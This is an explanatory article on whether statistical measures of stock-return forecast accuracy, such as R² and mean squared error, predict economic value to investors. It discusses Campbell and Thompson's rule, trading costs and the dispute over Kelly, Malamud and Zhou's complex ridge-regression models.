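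A monthly R² of half a percent sounds worthless. Campbell and Thompson show why it may not be, using the mean-variance investor. Suppose that

r(t+1) = μ + x(t) + e(t+1)

where μ is the average excess return, x is a predictor with a mean of zero and e is unpredictable. Let S be the market's Sharpe ratio and R² the share of the variance of returns that x explains.

An investor who cannot see x holds the same position every month, μ divided by γ times the total variance of returns, and earns S²/γ on average. An investor who sees x expects μ + x and divides by γ times the variance of e alone, because x is no longer a source of risk. The average return is then

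(S² + R²) / (γ × (1 − R²))

Subtracting S²/γ and dividing by it gives the proportional increase in return:

(R² / (1 − R²)) × ((1 + S²) / S²)

When both numbers are small, this is approximately R²/S². A predictor's R² should therefore be compared with the squared Sharpe ratio, not with 100%.

Under Campbell and Thompson's restrictions, the smoothed earnings-price ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. The market's monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, or about 1.2% when squared, so an investor who uses the earnings-price ratio to forecast returns raises their average return by 0.43/1.2, or about 36%. That is 5.2 percentage points a year for an investor with a risk aversion of one, and 1.7 points for one with a risk aversion of three.

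In annual data, they compare an R² of 7.9% with a squared Sharpe ratio of 11.8% and report an increase of 67%. The approximation is less accurate here, and the exact formula gives 81%.

Part of the extra return compensates the investor for extra risk. The informed investor's squared Sharpe ratio is (S² + R²)/(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.43% raises the annual Sharpe ratio by 17%, from 0.37 to 0.44. The rest of the extra return comes from taking larger positions. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) applies the same formula to a predictor with an annual R² of 14.6%, which would raise the Sharpe ratio from 0.37 to 0.58.

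The rule also helps check results that look too good. Campbell and Thompson argue that regressions with a large R² would be too profitable to believe. For example, Feng and colleagues' best monthly R² of 5.41% would have multiplied the average return by about six at the market's long-run Sharpe ratio.

The derivation assumes an investor who looks one period ahead, faces constant risk, and can borrow or bet against the market without limit or cost. It also assumes that the investor knows the true coefficients, which real investors have to estimate.

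### Certainty-equivalent gains

The certainty-equivalent gain is the fee an investor would pay to use a forecast instead of the historical mean. It excludes the part of the extra return that compensates for extra risk. In the simple setting above, it is half the increase in average return, or about R²/(2γ) a month. An R² of 0.43% is worth 2.6% a year to an investor with a risk aversion of one, 0.9% if risk aversion is three and 0.3% if it is ten.

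Campbell and Thompson calculated the gains under more realistic conditions. Their investor has a risk aversion of three, estimates the variance from the past five years and keeps between 0% and 150% in stocks. The table compares their results for monthly forecasts with coefficients fixed by theory with the gain that the simple formula implies, which is twice the monthly R²:

| Forecast based on | Period | Monthly R² | Implied gain a year | Simulated gain a year |
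|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 1927–1956 | 0.63% | 1.26% | 0.11% |
| | 1956–1980 | 0.67% | 1.34% | 1.46% |
| | 1980–2005 | −0.54% | −1.08% | −1.32% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1927–1956 | 1.04% | 2.08% | 1.80% |
| | 1956–1980 | 0.30% | 0.60% | −0.51% |
| | 1980–2005 | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0.74% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 1927–1956 | 1.33% | 2.66% | 1.89% |
| | 1956–1980 | 0.51% | 1.02% | −0.04% |
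| | 1980–2005 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.46% |

From 1956 to 1980, both earnings-based forecasts had smaller squared errors than the historical mean but left the investor slightly worse off. One likely reason is the limit on borrowing. At a standard deviation of 3.5% a month, this investor reaches the 150% limit with a forecast of only 0.55%, and a higher forecast doesn't change the position. Another likely reason is that the variance estimate changes over time, which makes errors do more harm in calm months than in turbulent ones.

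Cenesizoglu and Timmermann (2012), in *Do Return Prediction Models Add Economic Value?*, also found only a weak positive correlation between statistical accuracy and economic value across a large set of models. Accuracy explained only a small part of the differences in economic value, and many models with a higher MSFE than a constant premium still added value when they guided an investor's portfolio. The models forecast volatility as well as the mean, so a model could add value by cutting positions before turbulent months, a benefit that the MSFE of its return forecasts does not measure.

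The connection can be even weaker with several assets. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke report that measures based on mean squared error often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. They derive a risk-adjusted error measure and show that the root mean squared error is a special case of it under quite restrictive assumptions.

Two forecasts with equal squared errors can cause an investor very different losses. Suppose two stocks have the same volatility and a correlation of 0.9. One forecaster overestimates both returns by 1 percentage point, and another overestimates the first and underestimates the second by the same amount. Their squared errors are equal, but a mean-variance investor's risk-adjusted loss is 19 times as large with the second forecaster. The first forecaster's errors lead the investor to hold somewhat too much of both stocks.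 The second's make a low-risk bet on one stock against the other look attractive, so the investor takes a large position in it.

Welch and Goyal were less favourable about forecasts of the market as a whole, concluding that their models would not have helped an investor who had only the data available at the time. Their monthly scores support this. Equity issuing had a restricted R² of −1.00% over the last 30 years of the test. Even if 0.3 points of that R² came from the adjustment for extra coefficients, the simple formula implies a loss of about 1.4% a year for an investor with a risk aversion of three.

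### Trading costs

These gains do not account for trading costs. Campbell and Thompson argue that gains of half a percentage point a year, which they describe as common in their results, would cover substantial costs, and that an investor using the historical mean also has to rebalance. But such gains were common mainly before 1980. With coefficients fixed by theory, seven of their 11 monthly forecasts gained at least half a point a year from 1956 to 1980, compared with one from 1980 to 2005.

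Two forecasts with the same R² can have very different trading costs, which neither the MSFE nor the hit rate measures. For an investor with a risk aversion of three, in a market with a monthly standard deviation of 4.5%, a forecast with a monthly R² of 0.5% is worth about 1% a year before costs. If the predictor is uncorrelated from month to month, the investor trades about seven times total wealth each year, and a cost of 0.1% of the amount traded takes 0.7 points of the gain. If the predictor has a month-to-month correlation of 0.98, the investor trades about one times total wealth each year, which takes 0.1 points.

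Investors can reduce these costs by trading only part of the way to the new position. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (Wright, 2026) adjusts the forecasts themselves, giving most weight to errors that would trigger expensive trades. In a test on stock-index futures during a falling market, this raised the Sharpe ratio from −3.62 to −2.29, but the strategy still lost heavily.

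### Thousands of features and twelve months of data

The choice of score matters most in a dispute over very large models. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024), Kelly, Malamud and Zhou argue that a forecast can be valuable even if its R² is negative, and that Welch and Goyal were pessimistic because they relied on R².

"The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction" starts with 15 predictors, 14 from Welch and Goyal's data plus the previous month's market return. Each pair of features is the sine and cosine of a randomly weighted sum of these predictors, and repeating this with new random weights produces up to 12,000 features. A ridge regression trained on windows of 12, 60 or 120 months then forecasts the next month's market return. The investor's position each month equals the forecast.

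With more features than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly. "Ridgeless" regression picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. As the number of features grows, that sum falls, so the forecasts become less extreme even without an explicit penalty. Kelly and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with the best penalty, both the R² and the Sharpe ratio rise as features are added.

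The table gives some of their results for 1930 to 2020. The large model has 12,000 features, and the "linear" model uses the 15 predictors untransformed. The R² is measured against a forecast of zero. The information ratio is like a Sharpe ratio for the part of the strategy's return that holding the market does not explain.

| Model | Window | R² | Sharpe ratio | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
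| Linear, no penalty | 12 months | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 12 months | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Large, heavy penalty | 12 months | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Linear, no penalty | 120 months | −26.6% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Linear, heavy penalty | 120 months | 0.1% | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Large, heavy penalty | 120 months | 0.3% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The linear model in the second row has a negative R² but a Sharpe ratio of 0.46. This is possible because multiplying every forecast by the same positive constant changes the squared errors but not the Sharpe ratio of positions proportional to the forecasts. Doubling every position, for example, doubles both the average return and the standard deviation. In the five-return example, the forecasts of −1% and −3% have very different R² values, but positions proportional to them have the same Sharpe ratio of 0.25.

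By a rough calculation, the forecasts in the second row were nearly three times too large. Scaled down by the best factor, they would have had an R² of about +1.7%.

After accounting for risk, an investor who took those forecasts at face value would still have done worse than one who held only Treasury bills, because the payoff formula above has the same sign as the R² against zero. The Sharpe ratio measures the performance of an investor who corrects the scale, which anyone can do by shrinking positions until the portfolio has a chosen volatility. But scaling cannot fix every bad R², as the first row of the table shows.

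A Sharpe ratio also has to be compared with a benchmark. In Kelly and colleagues' table, 0.47 is the timing strategy's own Sharpe ratio, although they describe it in the introduction as an improvement on buying and holding. In their study of overfitting, Guo and colleagues calculate a Sharpe ratio of 0.51 for the market from 1931 to 2020, with returns scaled in the same way. By itself, the timing strategy is therefore no better than the market, but an investor can gain by combining the two. The strategy's information ratio is 0.31, so the best combination has a Sharpe ratio of √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60.

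### A momentum strategy in disguise

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but denies that the model learned anything from its twelve months of data. When there are more features than months, the ridgeless forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in the training window:

forecast = w₁ × last month's return + w₂ × the return before that + … + w₁₂ × the oldest return

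The weights depend only on the predictors. With thousands of random features, they depend on how similar the current predictors are to those of each past month, which is approximately

similarity = exp(−2 × distance²)

A month at a distance of 0.3 has a similarity of 0.84, and one at a distance of 1 has a similarity of 0.14.

Most of the predictors move slowly, so the latest month is usually the most similar, and recent returns get the largest weights. The result is a momentum strategy, which holds more of the market after it has risen. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look less similar and the positions shrink. Kelly and colleagues noted that their model cut its position before 14 of 15 recessions and inferred that it had learned to do so, but Nagel attributes the cuts to the volatility of the predictors.

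With decades of data, the same method could search for distant months with similar conditions and average the returns that followed, but twelve months are too few.

Nagel built a simple rule with the same two features. It gives linearly declining weights to the last 12 monthly returns and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model on returns without volatility scaling. After controlling for the market and the simple rule, the large model's excess return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant (t = 0.9). Nearly all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

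Nagel also tested whether the large model's gains came from learning or luck by adding artificial movements to the returns, so that gains tended to reverse instead of continuing. A model that learned from its data should have begun to bet on reversals, but the large model kept following momentum and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictive content from the predictors but preserved their persistence and changing volatility, and the strategy earned nearly the same excess return as before.

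### The reply and the historical mean

Kelly and Malamud replied to this and other criticism in *Understanding the Virtue of Complexity* (2025). According to Guo and colleagues, Kelly and Malamud object that Nagel derived the simple rule from their results after the fact, so it was not an existing strategy that their model should have had to beat. They also argue that rules based on the volatility of the predictors describe the model better than momentum does.

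Another critic, Daniel Buncic, found that the advantage of complexity disappears if the forecasts from different sets of random features are averaged before scoring. Nagel reports their reply that an average of many small models is in effect a large model.

The hindsight objection is partly valid if the question is whether an investor in 1940 would have known the simple rule, but it does not explain why the model kept following momentum in data where momentum lost money.

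Guo and colleagues avoid the objection by using a ready-made benchmark, the average return over the same 12 months. They also question the missing intercept in Kelly and colleagues' regressions. Kelly and Malamud had defended omitting it on the grounds that the average monthly return is only 0.7%. But the regressions use returns divided by their recent volatility, and these scaled returns average 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Without an intercept, the coefficients on the features have to account for this average.

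These are Guo and colleagues' results for 12-month windows and the heavy penalty. The t-statistics test the excess return over 1931 to 2020, first after allowing for the market and then after also allowing for the strategy based on the 12-month mean:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 1931–1974 | Sharpe ratio, 1975–2020 | t, market | t, market and 12-month mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.46 | 0.56 | – | – |
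| 12-month mean | 0.52 | 0.35 | 2.70 | – |
| Large model with intercept | 0.55 | 0.35 | 2.91 | 1.16 |
| Large model without intercept | 0.54 | 0.39 | 3.02 | 1.81 |
| The same, with centred features | 0.21 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.14 |

When the large model includes an intercept, its returns have a correlation of 0.97 with those of the 12-month mean, and the model adds nothing significant beyond that mean. Subtracting each feature's average, which stops the features from standing in for an intercept, removes most of the original model's performance. When Guo and colleagues replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen dates and selected the penalty by cross-validation, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.43, the same as with the real features.

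The case is weaker for the model Kelly and colleagues actually used. Its returns have a correlation of only 0.50 with those of the 12-month mean, and its remaining t-statistic of 1.81 is just short of the usual 1.96 threshold. Nagel's volatility-timed rule may account for some of what is left.

A 12-month average return is a momentum signal, so the two critiques largely agree. The model's positions followed the past year's returns, a strategy that was profitable until the 1970s but has not been clearly profitable since. R² and the Sharpe ratio led to different conclusions about the model, but neither could show whether it had learned anything. Finding that out required comparing the model with simple rules and testing it on data where the right answer was known.

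### Why profit scores are hard to rely on

Profits depend on choices unrelated to the forecast, so the same forecasts could be worthless to one investor and useful to a more risk-averse one. With the 150% limit and a standard deviation of 4.5%, an investor with a risk aversion of one reaches the limit at any forecast above 0.30% a month, and would ignore most of the variation in a typical set of forecasts. An investor with a risk aversion of ten would reach it only above 3.0%.

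The sample period matters as much. Trading on the 12-month mean earned a higher Sharpe ratio than the market before 1975 and a much lower one afterwards. A researcher who tries several trading rules, levels of risk aversion and start dates has many chances to find a profit by luck.

Profits are also noisy. If returns are independent, the standard error of the difference between two annual Sharpe ratios is about

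√(2 × (1 − correlation of the two strategies) / years)

In Campbell and Thompson's example, an investor who sees the predictor has a Sharpe ratio of 0.44, compared with 0.37 for one who doesn't. The two investors' strategies have a correlation of about 0.85, so after 50 years the standard error of the difference in Sharpe ratios is 0.08, which is larger than the gain. A test at the 5% level would need more than 400 years of data for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Clark-West test would need about 120 years.
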